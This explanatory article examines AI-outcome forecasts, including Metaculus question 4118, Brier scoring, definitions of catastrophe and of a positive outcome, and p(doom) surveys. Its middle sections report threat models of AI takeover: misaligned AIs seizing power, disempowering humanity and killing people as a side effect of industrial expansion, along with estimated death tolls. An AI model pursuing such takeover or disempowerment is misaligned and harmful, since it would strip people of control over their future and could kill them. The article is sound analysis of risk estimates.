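# Forecasting whether humanity will reach a stable, positive world with radically smarter-than-human AI before a catastrophe

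## The question and the forecasting terms it relies on

Forecasts about the long-run outcome of artificial intelligence often give one probability for a compound event: AI far more capable than any human arrives, the world that follows is good and stays good, and no catastrophe comes first. The best-known such forecast comes from Metaculus, a website where the public posts probabilities for future events. In question 4118 (2020), Metaculus asks whether there will be a positive transition to a world with radically smarter-than-human AI. The question opened on 23 April 2020 and closes on 1 January 2300. The community prediction, which aggregates users' forecasts, was 50% in October 2025.

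Radically smarter-than-human AI, or superintelligence, is AI that far exceeds the best humans in practically every intellectual field. A transition to a world with superintelligence is positive if people judge its outcome good, by a standard that the question has to state. Much of the difficulty in interpreting the 50% comes from that standard.

### How the forecast has moved

Four readings of the community prediction cover a little over five years.

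| Date | Community prediction | Range | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undated, probably before mid-February 2021 | 65% | – | 109 forecasts |
| January 2025 | 55% | 29% to 75% | 400 forecasters |
| April 2025 | 50.8% | 22% to 75% | 423 forecasters |
| October 2025 | 50% | – | 451 forecasters |

The 65% comes from an early export of forecasting data, most likely made with Metaforecast, a search engine for probabilities from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. The export is undated, but it contains figures for other questions that *Added smarkets* (Sempere, 2021), an update to Metaforecast's data, replaced on 16 February 2021. The 65% therefore probably dates from the question's first ten months. It is based on 109 forecasts from at most 109 people, since one person can post several. By October 2025, at least four times as many people had made forecasts. The fall from 65% to 50% may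 reflect people who changed their minds, newcomers who were more pessimistic from the start, or both, and the totals don't show how much each contributed.

The community prediction is a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts, so half of the weighted forecasts lie above it and half below. The range beside it runs from the lower quartile to the upper quartile. In April 2025, about a quarter of the forecasts were at 22% or lower and about a quarter were at 75% or higher. The range measures disagreement among forecasters. It is not a margin of error, and the true probability could lie outside it.

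The quartiles also show that the decline in early 2025 was in the middle and lower part of the Metaculus distribution. In January, the lower and upper quartiles were 29% and 75%. Three months later, the lower quartile had fallen seven points and the median about four, while the upper quartile was still 75%.

### What the title, dates and background text establish

Every forecasting question needs resolution criteria, the rules that determine which answer counts as correct. Another Metaculus question concerns whether there will be zero living humans on 1 January 2100. Its text, which Sempere (2021), in *Fixed typos*, copied into Metaforecast's data, defines a human as a biological creature that descends from the humans of about the year 2000 through an unbroken chain of live births, or that could have viable offspring with them. The definition excludes AIs and "ems", which are computer emulations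 of human minds, so forecasters know that a world with only AIs and ems would count as having zero living humans.

The title of question 4118 requires both that a world with superintelligence comes about and that the transition to it is positive. The dates allow almost 280 years for this, so no living forecaster will see the end of the period, and forecasts will be hard to score. The background text begins with the observation that a world with superintelligence would probably be very different from the present one, then turns to a 2003 essay on the ethics of advanced AI by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

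In the passage that Metaculus quotes, Bostrom finds it hard to think of any problem that a superintelligence could not solve or at least help solve. With advanced nanotechnology, it could eliminate disease, poverty, environmental destruction and unnecessary suffering. It could give people an indefinite lifespan by stopping and reversing ageing, or by letting them upload themselves and continue as minds running on computers. It could also enlarge their intellectual and emotional capabilities and help create a highly appealing world of experience for them to live in.

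Bostrom was describing what a superintelligence could do and did not set a minimum for a positive world. A forecaster who takes the passage as the standard for "positive" will be forecasting something close to utopia, while another may treat it as background and count as positive any future in which people are better off than today. Bostrom also lists uploading as a benefit, but if every person on Earth had chosen to upload by 2100, Metaculus would have to record human extinction under its definition of "human".

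### Subjective probability, calibration and scoring

Forecasters on question 4118 post subjective probabilities, which express how strongly a person expects an event given what that person knows. These probabilities cannot be frequencies, because humanity will go through the arrival of superintelligence at most once, so nobody can count how often it goes well. In betting terms, someone whose probability is 50% should be indifferent between a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens and one that pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads.

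Two well-informed people can hold different subjective probabilities without either making an error, but each person's probabilities must be consistent with one another. For example, someone who assigns 50% to question 4118 must also assign at least 50% to superintelligence arriving before 2300, because the event in the question includes that arrival.

Forecasters are well calibrated if the events to which they give 70% happen about 70% of the time, those to which they give 20% happen about 20% of the time, and so on. Calibration has to be judged over many forecasts, because one outcome is almost no evidence of it. Forecasts can also be well calibrated without being useful. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

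Scoring rules reward calibration and informativeness together. A common one, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters can expect their best score by reporting what they actually believe. Take someone who believes that an event is 70% likely. An honest report has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. A report of 100% has an expected score of 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30, which is worse. More generally, a person who believes *q* and reports *p* can expect

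*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The forecaster cannot change the first term on the right. The second term penalizes misreporting and is zero only when *p* equals *q*. If the score were the unsquared distance between forecast and outcome, the same person would expect a score of 0.42 from reporting honestly and 0.30 from claiming certainty, and so would do better to exaggerate.

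*Exploring Metaculus community predictions* reports that Metaculus's community prediction had a Brier score of 0.126 on questions that had resolved by 13 March 2023, about half the score from always answering 50%. A reader who checked the figure got 0.092, which covers only the forecasts standing at the moment of resolution, when most of the uncertainty had gone. The 0.126 figure covers forecasts over the whole life of each question, so it is more relevant to an event that may be generations away, although it still comes from questions that ran for a few years.

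### Combining many forecasts into one

In its *FAQ*, Metaculus calls itself a forecasting platform and "aggregation engine". Aggregation means combining many people's forecasts into a single number. It tends to improve accuracy because people make different mistakes, which partly cancel when one person is too hopeful and another too gloomy.

The method of combining forecasts can change the result considerably. On the question about human extinction by 2100, Sempere recorded a median of 1% and a mean of 7%. A minority of forecasters with high numbers pulled the mean up but barely affected the median, which depends on how many forecasts are above the middle, not how far above they are. Question 4118 has a median of 50%, which could come from forecasters who all put the chance near 50% or from two opposed camps. Its forecasts are spread over most of the scale, and the wide quartile range in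 April 2025 rules out the first explanation.

In *Metaculus is not an aggregator of expert predictions*, an online exchange about how to present such figures, the participants accept that most Metaculus forecasters have no expertise in the subject they forecast. One participant replies that Metaculus's track record still compares well with those of many AI experts and superforecasters, people with top accuracy records in tournaments of short-range questions. This is a fair defence of the crowd's general skill, but it carries less weight here because individual errors cancel only if everyone is estimating the same quantity. If forecasters have different events in mind, the aggregate is an average of answers to different questions.

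### The parts of the event that need a definition

"Radically smarter" is the easiest part of the question to define. Brundage (2015), reviewing Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, describes a superintelligence as a system that "vastly exceeds human levels of intelligence in virtually all areas". This is a much higher standard than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match humans across a broad range of intellectual tasks.

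Metaculus users treat AGI and superintelligence as separate milestones. A question by the user casens, *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be ...?*, concerns the gap between "weak", or modest, AGI and the first superintelligence. The median of 283 forecasters was about 42 months, with quartiles of about 12 and 142 months, and they gave a 10.7% probability to a gap of more than 50 years. A delay of a few years barely affects whether superintelligence arrives by 2300. It matters more for when to judge the outcome, because a world could look healthy with human-level AI and go wrong in the years after.

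"Positive" could mean that humanity survives, that most people live better than they do now, or that the future is close to the best one available. Someone could think survival very likely but a near-best future unlikely. Defining "positive" also requires settling whose good counts and who decides.

Metaculus's title does not include the word "stable", though a transition to a world suggests something more lasting than a good decade. Suppose superintelligence arrives in 2040, life improves for twenty years, and civilization collapses in 2060. A forecaster could argue either way about whether a positive transition took place. A state of the world is stable if it is very unlikely to be undone, whether it is good or bad. A dictatorship that nobody could ever remove would be stable, so a forecast of a stable, positive world has to include both properties.

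"Before a catastrophe" is likewise missing from the title, and adding it changes the event. For example, a nuclear war could kill a tenth of humanity in 2035, after which civilisation could recover and, in 2200, build a superintelligence that serves people well. This seems to count as a yes under the title's wording, but it is a no if the good outcome must come before any catastrophe. The two versions agree only if the catastrophe must be existential, meaning human extinction or the permanent destruction of most of humanity's long-term potential, because humanity could not recover from that. Metaculus covers catastrophes separately, in its Ragnarök series of questions.

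### How one view of the future can produce 30% and 70%

Two imaginary forecasters, Ada and Ben, divide the future into the same four possibilities and agree on the probability of each.

| What happens before 2300 | Probability | Ada counts it as positive | Ben counts it as positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence arrives; people thrive and stay in control | 30% | Yes | Yes |
| Superintelligence arrives; people live long, comfortable lives but permanently lose control of their future | 40% | No | Yes |
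| Superintelligence arrives; humanity dies out | 20% | No | No |
| No superintelligence arrives | 10% | No | No |

Ada thinks that a world in which humans no longer decide anything important is a failure, however pleasant it is, and she posts a forecast of 30%. Ben thinks most people would call an end to disease and poverty a positive outcome, and he posts 70%. Someone who saw only the two numbers would think that Ada was pessimistic about AI and Ben was optimistic.

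The observer would make a further mistake by subtracting each forecast from 100% to get that person's p(doom), the informal name for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. That would give 70% for Ada and 30% for Ben, although both put human extinction at 20%. The remainder also includes futures in which superintelligence never arrives and, for Ada, the comfortable world without human control. Likewise, the 50% forecast on the real question does not imply that forecasters see an even chance of doom.

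A crowd of 200 Adas and 200 Bens would have a lower quartile of 30%, an upper quartile of 70% and a median halfway between, at 50%. Metaculus's figures in April 2025 were similar, at 22%, 75% and 50.8%, even though everyone in the imagined crowd agrees about the future. The similarity doesn't show that real forecasters differ for the same reason, and many of them surely do expect different things from AI. But we can't tell from a median and two quartiles how much of the spread comes from different expectations and how much from different readings of the word "positive".

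Scoring the forecasts would not settle this either. If the second possibility came true and Metaculus resolved the question as yes, Ben would have a Brier score of 0.09 and Ada would have 0.49. If Metaculus resolved it as no given the same outcome, their scores would be swapped. If Metaculus had instead asked about each row of the table as a separate question, Ada and Ben would have given the same four probabilities and earned the same scores.

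## What counts as a catastrophe

Forecasters disagree about which futures count as catastrophic, just as Ada and Ben disagreed about which count as good. Some define a catastrophe as at least a million deaths, some as human extinction, and some as a permanent loss of human control, even if nobody dies. The same person can therefore give a probability of 20% under one definition and 2% under another without changing their view of the future.

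### Thresholds that count deaths

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) uses the lowest threshold for catastrophe in recent work. It is a Delphi study, in which experts rate something anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their ratings. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries assessed 24 kinds of AI risk, each rating only the risks they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. Assuming no new safeguards, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm by late 2030. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as skill at deception or weapons design.

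On the study's scale, harm is catastrophic if it involves more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilization, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy. These harms vary greatly in severity. Hurricane Katrina passed the financial threshold. Authoritarian lock-in, in which a regime entrenches itself for a very long time, also qualifies, though Saeri and colleagues concede that it may be closer in severity to a hundred million deaths than to one million. They also acknowledge that some experts may have focused on one type of harm and neglected the others. Nobody can tell how much of the 21.5% reflects mass death and how much reflects expensive cyberattacks.

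The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used a much higher bar, the death of a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people. Its forecasts for AI by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. The tournament had different participants, so the definition cannot explain the whole gap, but a death toll 800 times as high must explain much of it.

Metaculus uses nearly the same threshold in its Ragnarök series, a set of questions about disasters that could kill a large part of humanity. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, written by the series' author, defines a catastrophe as a fall of at least 10% in the human population within five years. It defines a near extinction as a fall that starts that way and reaches at least 95% within 25 years.

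How far a population falls depends on births and on how quickly people die, as well as on how many die. Births now exceed deaths by roughly 70 million a year, so a 10% fall in five years would take more than a billion extra deaths if births carried on as usual. A series of famines that killed a billion people over thirty years might not produce a 10% fall in any five-year period.

Every near extinction is also a 10% fall, and every 10% fall involves far more than a million deaths, so a consistent forecaster won't give a more severe threshold a higher probability than a less severe one. Extinction counts as near extinction only if it happens fast enough. A gradual decline to extinction over two centuries would not meet the 25-year condition.

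### Catastrophes that need not kill anyone

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. This includes a totalitarian regime that nobody could ever remove, even if it came to power without killing anyone, but excludes a disaster that killed most people if the survivors recovered and resumed scientific and technological progress. Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 6, and the chance of one caused by unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with humanity's, at 1 in 10.

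Disempowerment is humanity's permanent loss of control over its future, with or without mass death. It overlaps with existential catastrophe, but people disagree about how much. The following cases show where the definitions agree and differ.

| What happens | Over 1 million deaths | Population falls 10% in 5 years | Population falls 95% in 25 years | Extinction | Disempowerment | Existential catastrophe |
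|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pandemic kills 20 million people and the world recovers | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| A nuclear war cuts the population by 20% in two years; civilization recovers | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| A plague kills 96% of people in four years; the survivors rebuild | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Everyone dies within a year | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
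| AI takes permanent control, kills nobody and disregards human values | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI successors take permanent control and act on values that people endorse | No | No | No | No | Disputed | Disputed |
| A human dictatorship rules the world and nobody can ever remove it | No | No | No | No | Disputed | Yes |

Judged by deaths, the plague is among the worst events imaginable and the bloodless AI takeover is not a catastrophe at all, but under Ord's definition the takeover is worse. The forecast probability of a 95% fall in population is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the probability of existential catastrophe, because humanity would recover from some such falls, and some permanent disasters would not reduce the population.

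The dictatorship is disputed for a different reason. A few humans would still control humanity's future, so a forecaster who worries mainly about AI seizing power might not count it as disempowerment, even though humanity as a whole would have lost control.

### The Ragnarök series as a chain of questions

Some Ragnarök questions call for a conditional forecast, which is the probability of an event if some other event happens. Three of the questions form a chain that ends with AI bringing humanity close to extinction. The first, *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (Tamay, 2018), covers whether the population will fall that far within any five-year period. The second, *Ragnarök Question Series* (Metaculus, 2018), covers how likely an AI failure is to be the cause if a global catastrophe occurs. The third, *Ragnarök Question Series* (Metaculus, 2019), covers how likely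 an AI catastrophe, if one occurs, is to reduce the population by 95% or more.

The probability that all three things happen is the product:

P(AI causes near extinction) = P(10% fall) × P(AI is the cause, given a 10% fall) × P(95% fall, given an AI catastrophe).

The early export of forecasts that has 65% for question 4118 also has 24% for a 10% fall in population by 2100, 22% for AI being the cause if that happens, and 51% for a fall caused by AI reaching 95% or more. Multiplying the first two gives a 5.3% chance of an AI catastrophe, and multiplying that by the third gives about a 2.7% chance of near extinction through AI. This is compatible with the export's median of 1% for human extinction by 2100 if forecasters expect most near extinctions to leave some survivors.

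The 2.7% figure excludes many outcomes that could prevent a positive transition, such as a takeover that everyone survives, a permanent dictatorship, or a catastrophe between 2100 and 2300, although question 4118 covers those two centuries. The figure also includes some disasters that are not existential, because 5% of today's population is about 400 million people, and that many survivors might rebuild. An AI much weaker than a superintelligence could satisfy every condition if it launched nuclear missiles by mistake.

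Forecasters also have to decide when to count AI as the cause of a catastrophe. If terrorists used an AI system to design a pathogen they could not have designed themselves, one forecaster might blame AI and another biotechnology. A companion question in the series requires the deployment of AI to be the principal cause, but that does not settle this case.

Metaculus users have revised all three forecasts since the export. The forecasts in Tamay's *Ragnarök Question Series* were 30%, 37% and 68% in about October 2024. In late October 2025, the forecast for Tamay's population question was 35%, from 413 forecasters, and the forecast for a 95% fall was 30%, from 304 forecasters. The latest forecast for AI as the cause, in Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series*, is 25%, from 468 forecasters.

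| Readings | 10% fall by 2100 | AI is the cause | Fall of 95% or more | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early export | 24% | 22% | 51% | 2.7% |
| About October 2024 | 30% | 37% | 68% | 7.5% |
| Latest | 35% | 25% | 30% | 2.6% |

The product nearly tripled and then returned to where it began. Forecasters now consider a huge loss of life more likely, but think an AI catastrophe is less likely to go on to kill almost everyone, so comparing only the first and last products hides these changes in opinion.

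The forecast for a 95% fall has been the least steady, dropping from 68% with 226 forecasters to 45% with 241. Metaculus gives quartiles of 13% and 86% for the later forecast, so at least a quarter of the forecasts treated near extinction as improbable even after an AI catastrophe, and at least a quarter treated it as very likely. When forecasts are spread this widely, a few new or revised ones can shift the median a long way, which probably explains more of the 23-point drop than any discovery about AI does.

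Forecasts on the other two questions also vary widely. The middle half ran from 10% to 60% on Tamay's population question and from 10% to 50% on whether AI would be the cause. A person at the lower quartile on all three questions would arrive at 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.13, or about 0.13%, while a person at the upper quartile on all three would arrive at 26%, 200 times as much. The 2.6% is the product of three medians from overlapping but different groups of people, so it may not be what any one person believes.

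*Some global catastrophic risk estimates* reports forecasts from September 2023, weighted by forecasters' past accuracy. They put the chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 6.16% and the chance of it killing nearly everyone at 3.39%. For nuclear war, the figures were 2.86% and 0.06%. AI was therefore rated about twice as likely as nuclear war to kill a tenth of humanity, but more than fifty times as likely to kill nearly everyone. Anyone ranking risks has to choose a threshold first, because the gap between two risks can be much larger at one threshold than at another.

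### Paul Christiano's separate numbers

In 2023 Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend), gave separate probabilities for several versions of "doom". He gave a 22% chance of AI takeover, a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future within the same ten years.

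The three numbers overlap. The 22% for takeover consists of 15% for takeover by systems that humans build and 7% for takeover by the still smarter systems that those might build. The 20% for mass death consists of 11% through a takeover and 9% through other events, such as a more destructive war during a period of rapid technological change. Christiano reached 46% by adding three non-overlapping risks: the 22% for takeover, the 9% for mass death without a takeover, and 15% for other permanent mistakes, such as a dystopia or unwise commitments.

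All these figures describe Christiano's view on one day. His answer is 20% if the question is whether people will die and 46% if it is whether the future will turn out badly. Public lists of p(doom) figures tend to give 50% for him, which is close to 46%, the broadest of the three. Nearly a third of that 46% involves neither a takeover nor most people dying, and Christiano would not describe all of it as coming "from AI".

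Christiano said the numbers were rough, with half a significant figure, and that a forecast of 50% one day might be 66% the next and 33% the day after. The 9% appears once as the chance that most humans die and once as an addition to the chance of extinction, and Christiano later acknowledged treating the two as about the same. "Most" meant more than half, so a disaster with three billion survivors would count as most humans dying but would be far from extinction.

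### How many people would die in a takeover

Christiano's figures imply that at least half of takeovers would kill most people within a decade. Ryan Greenblatt examines the death toll from a takeover in more detail in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which Greenblatt describes as low-effort and very speculative. If misaligned AIs seize effectively all power, Greenblatt expects about 50% of living people to die and puts the chance of literal extinction at about 25%.

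Greenblatt's 50% is the average share of people who die, not the chance that everyone dies. Greenblatt gives a 25% chance of extinction and estimates that about 35% of people die on average in the other 75% of cases, so the overall average is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or roughly 0.5.

Most of the extinction risk comes from industrial expansion. AIs with complete power and no interest in people would probably kill them as a by-product of growth, for example by boiling the oceans or taking the Earth apart for material. But Greenblatt estimates that sparing people would delay the AIs' expansion by less than a year and reduce the resources they could eventually reach by well under a billionth. A very slight preference for human survival might therefore be enough, and Greenblatt thinks there is about a 70% chance that such a preference exists and suffices. After some adjustments, this leaves a 15% chance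 of extinction through industrial expansion. The rest of the risk comes from AIs that actively want to kill people, which Greenblatt considers unlikely, and from the violence of the takeover itself, since mass killing could make it easier to gain or keep power.

The argument depends on whether misaligned AIs would care about people even slightly. One reader of Redwood Research's notes accepted the argument but could not put the chance of this above 10% to 15%, reasoning that AIs that had come to care about actual humans would probably not have been misaligned enough to take over. Another published reply put expected deaths from a takeover at about 89%. Neither side can test its view, and Greenblatt thinks the answer should barely change what people do now, since humanity would be disempowered in either case.

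The choice of endpoint makes a large difference to a forecast. Combining Christiano's 22% for takeover with Greenblatt's 25% for extinction given takeover gives a 5.5% chance of extinction by that route. Someone who accepted both estimates could truthfully give the risk from AI as 22% or 5.5%, depending on whether they meant takeover or extinction.

Sources define even extinction differently. Redwood Research's notes count it only if every human is dead within 300 years because of the takeover. Unlike Metaculus, they treat people who freely chose to upload their minds as survivors. Greenblatt counts a person as dead if an AI has rewritten their mind beyond recognition without their consent, even if their body lives on.

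### What AI safety leaders mean by disempowerment

Surveys often combine extinction and disempowerment in one question. In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on existential risk and AI safety, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who let their answers be published, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of answers fell between 14% and 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. Nine people answered 70% or more, which raised the mean above the median.

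The comments show that respondents were answering different questions. One did not count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it, even if humans as they exist today were gone. Another counted only futures in which humanity had lost control and few or none of its values survived, which excluded a deliberate handover to successors who shared those values. A third put the chance of extinction below 10% and saw a significant chance of disempowerment, but added that disempowerment might not be bad. A fourth wondered how much control most people have over their own time even now.

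These readings directly affect the total. Suppose two respondents both assign 10% to extinction, 15% to a hostile AI takeover and 20% to a future in which benevolent AI successors make all the decisions. If only one of them counts the successors as disempowerment, they will answer 45% and 25%, and the whole gap will come from the definition, as it did with Ada and Ben.

Critics also objected to the choice of respondents. One argued that the summit selected heavily for people who already shared a particular set of ideas, gave them memos by some of the most central figures behind those ideas, and then polled them. The critic said this amplified views that cover perhaps 30% of thinking in the field. An organizer accepted that an event about existential risk did select for such people, but replied that many attendees had probably completed the survey before reading the memos. Another commentator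 objected that an average of everyone present mixes a few influential thinkers with many others, so it is a poor guide to what the leaders believe.

The 25% is also clearly biased upward, as the organizers noted, because people who think the danger is small rarely make a career of reducing it. Its bias relative to the whole field of AI safety is harder to judge, because the groups critics considered underrepresented include both campaigners for a pause in AI development, who tend to be more pessimistic than the median respondent, and academic machine-learning researchers, who tend to be less so. The figure is good evidence of the respondents' views, but only weak evidence of what experts in general think.

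### Why p(doom) figures are hard to compare

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists p(doom) figures of 99.99% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, about 20% from Elon Musk, 10% to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and 10% to 20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. As Axios notes, some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society. Amodei's figure, for instance, is for a catastrophic outcome, which need not mean extinction.

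Forecasts differ as much in the periods they cover as in the outcomes they count. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, has put the chance of human extinction within a decade of 2026 at more than 10%. The summit attendees were forecasting to 2100. Christiano's ten years begin whenever powerful AI arrives, so they have no calendar date. A 10% chance of extinction within ten years is far more alarming than a 10% chance by the end of the century, but the two look the same in a list of percentages.

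Some estimates also depend on a condition that lists of estimates tend to omit. Geoffrey Irving, a computer scientist who has worked at the UK's AI Security Institute, gives a 50% chance of doom if someone creates superintelligence. A person who agreed with him but thought superintelligence only 60% likely, and saw no other route to doom, would have an overall estimate of 30%. Christiano's 15% for takeover by systems that humans build also assumes that people will try to prevent it, and the figure without that effort was about 50%.

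One person can have two answers to the same question. Hinton's own reasoning leads him to a p(doom) above 50%, but he lowers it to between 10% and 20% after allowing for other people's opinions. Most people who give a p(doom) figure don't say whether it makes this allowance, and Hinton has called all such estimates wild guesses.

Splitting the figures by outcome can shrink an apparent disagreement or reveal a hidden one. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has given a p(doom) of about 12% and a probability of at least 9% for human extinction by 2050. Christiano's broadest figure is almost four times Buterin's p(doom), but Buterin is much more confident that doom, if it came, would kill most people. Extinction by 2050 makes up at least three quarters of Buterin's p(doom), while most people dying, a milder outcome, makes up less than half of Christiano's broadest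 figure.

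## What counts as a positive outcome

Humanity could avoid mass death, extinction and an AI takeover and still end up in a world that many people would not call positive. Forecasters use four standards, often without naming them. Under the survival standard, a future is positive if people are still alive in it. The improvement standard requires life to be better than it is today. The approval standard requires the people living in that future to approve of it. The potential standard requires the future to achieve a large share of the value humanity could have achieved.

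Suppose a superintelligence looks after ten billion people in 2300. If they live as the world's poorest people do now, their world meets the survival standard but not the improvement standard. If they are healthy, rich and safe, it meets both, but it fails the approval standard if they hate being looked after. Even if they are delighted, someone who thinks the galaxy could have held trillions of equally happy lives would say their world fell far short of its potential.

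Existing forecasting questions use different standards for a positive outcome. The Metaculus question about zero living humans in 2100 covers only survival. The research group AI Impacts gives the machine-learning researchers it surveys a five-point scale from extremely good to extremely bad, so the respondents decide much of what counts as good or bad. A prediction market and another survey try to measure the future against its potential.

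### Yudkowsky's "okay" outcome

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for arguing that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, created the market *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome* on Manifold, a site where people trade predictions for play money. An outcome is "okay" if existing humans do not suffer death or any other awful fate and the outcome achieves at least 20% of the value that humanity could have attained through an ideal transition.

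Yudkowsky's ideal is an AI that correctly carries out humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. His view of value is "cosmopolitan", so the lives of other kinds of beings can contribute to it. A galaxy of flourishing AIs would still not count as a positive outcome if they had killed everyone now alive to build it. A happy human population that never left Earth would probably not count either if most of the attainable value lies in other star systems.

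Traders in the market bet on why the outcome will be okay, assuming that it is, so the prices don't show how likely an okay outcome is. In March 2026, after 559 people had traded, the leading explanation, at 17%, was that something simple just works, such as training an AI on human data and then rewarding it for being unfailingly nice. The next two were alignment proving easier than Yudkowsky expects, at 15%, and AI systems successfully doing the alignment research themselves, at 13%. Worldwide coordination to delay powerful AI until humans have enhanced themselves was at 7%. A trader who gave an okay outcome a 20% chance would multiply these prices by 0.2 to get each explanation's overall probability, which is 3.4% for the leading one.

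Yudkowsky warns that a long list of ways to succeed can make success seem more likely than it is, because people tend to assign more probability to a category once someone divides it into parts. One of the options is a joke about this bias, and traders priced it at 3%.

In another option, civilization collapses before powerful AI arrives, and a wiser civilization follows that handles AI well. Yudkowsky counts this as okay even if many people now alive die. The market therefore applies a different standard to this route than to all the others, although at 2% the option has little effect on the prices.

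### Bensinger's survey of AI risk researchers

Yudkowsky sets a percentage, but *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (Bensinger, 2021) uses a verbal threshold. Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. Both questions asked how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less" than it could have been, one because of too little technical research on AI safety and the other because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended.

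| Cause of the lost value | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Too little technical safety research | 20% | about 30% |
| AI systems not doing what their deployers intended | 30% | about 40% |

Individual answers ranged from about 2% on both questions to 98% on one and 96% on the other. Bensinger had predicted in 2017 that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organizations would assign a probability above 10% to a claim much like the one about research. Of the 19 respondents from those organizations who did technical or strategy research, 11 (58%) assigned the claim about research a probability above 10%.

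"Could have been" needs a point of comparison. For the question about research, Bensinger suggested comparing the future with that of a similar world where ten thousand top researchers had the equivalent of 200 years to work on safety before advanced AI arrived. He ruled out a comparison with a world that received a perfect program from God. A future could therefore come close to his benchmark and still be much worse than the best possible future.

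The word "drastically" caused more trouble. One respondent, who answered 20% to both questions, could not tell whether to include a future that was great but could have been far better, and chose a figure between the two readings. Another gave 50% for AI systems not doing what their deployers intended, but only about 15% on a narrow reading. The 50% included futures that fell short because nobody ever developed sufficiently advanced AI.

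In a later discussion, Bensinger said that losing a tenth of all reachable galaxies would clearly be an existential catastrophe. Yudkowsky's 20% threshold is much more lenient. If humanity lost half the reachable galaxies but used the rest very well and nobody now alive came to harm, Yudkowsky would count the outcome as okay, while Bensinger would count it as an existential catastrophe.

### Five worlds and which of them are positive

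*Five Worlds of AI* (Aaronson and Barak, 2023) classifies possible futures by what happens in them rather than by how much value they contain. It first separates worlds where AI disappoints from worlds where it doesn't, then divides the second group by whether civilization continues in a recognizable form.

- In AI-Fizzle, progress runs out of steam fairly soon and AI has a limited effect, as nuclear power did.
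- In Futurama, AI matches the industrial revolution in importance, remains a tool, and does much more good than harm.
- In AI-Dystopia, the technology is similar, but it brings mass surveillance, job losses and entrenched inequality.
- In Singularia, AIs improve themselves until they are like a new species, and they treat people as benevolent gods would.
- In Paperclipalypse, equally powerful AIs are hostile or indifferent to people, who die out.

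Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024) is about the state of the world at the start of 2050. Manifold's *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?* leaves the decision to the site's moderators in 2150, so in practice it depends on the judgement of people alive then, much as the approval standard does. A second Manifold market, *Which AI future will we get?*, covers the same five worlds, and its creator calls it as much an opinion poll as a prediction market.

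| World | Metaculus, November 2025 (245 forecasters) | Moderators' market, December 2025 (77 traders) | Second market, 51 traders | Second market, 55 traders | Second market, 69 traders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | – | 10% | 20% | 0.7% | 6% |
| Futurama | 30.6% | 36% | 22% | 38% | 36% |
| AI-Dystopia | 24.4% | 9% | 9% | 18% | 9% |
| Singularia | 19% | 38% | 33% | 34% | 19% |
| Paperclipalypse | – | 7% | 16% | 9% | 30% |

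The three Metaculus figures leave 26% for all other outcomes. The second market has too few traders to be much use as a forecast. Its probability for AI-Fizzle fell from 20% to 0.7% as the number of traders listed on Manifold rose from 51 to 55, and its probability for Paperclipalypse more than tripled as that number rose from 55 to 69.

Only Singularia seems to clearly fit the title of question 4118. Futurama may be a better world than today's, but its AI is superhuman only in some areas, not radically smarter than humans as the title requires. On this reading, the Metaculus forecast for a positive transition by 2050 is 19%. Counting Futurama as positive too raises it to 49.6%, close to the 50% that Metaculus users give question 4118. The match is probably a coincidence, because question 4118 runs for another 250 years. Aaronson and Barak point out that humanity could move from one world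 to another, so a Futurama in 2050 might be a Singularia by 2200.

Forecasters could dispute whether Singularia counts as a positive outcome, because the AIs lead and people follow. Ada, the imaginary forecaster who required people to stay in control, would not count any of the five worlds as a positive transition. People do have control in Futurama, but that world has no superintelligence.

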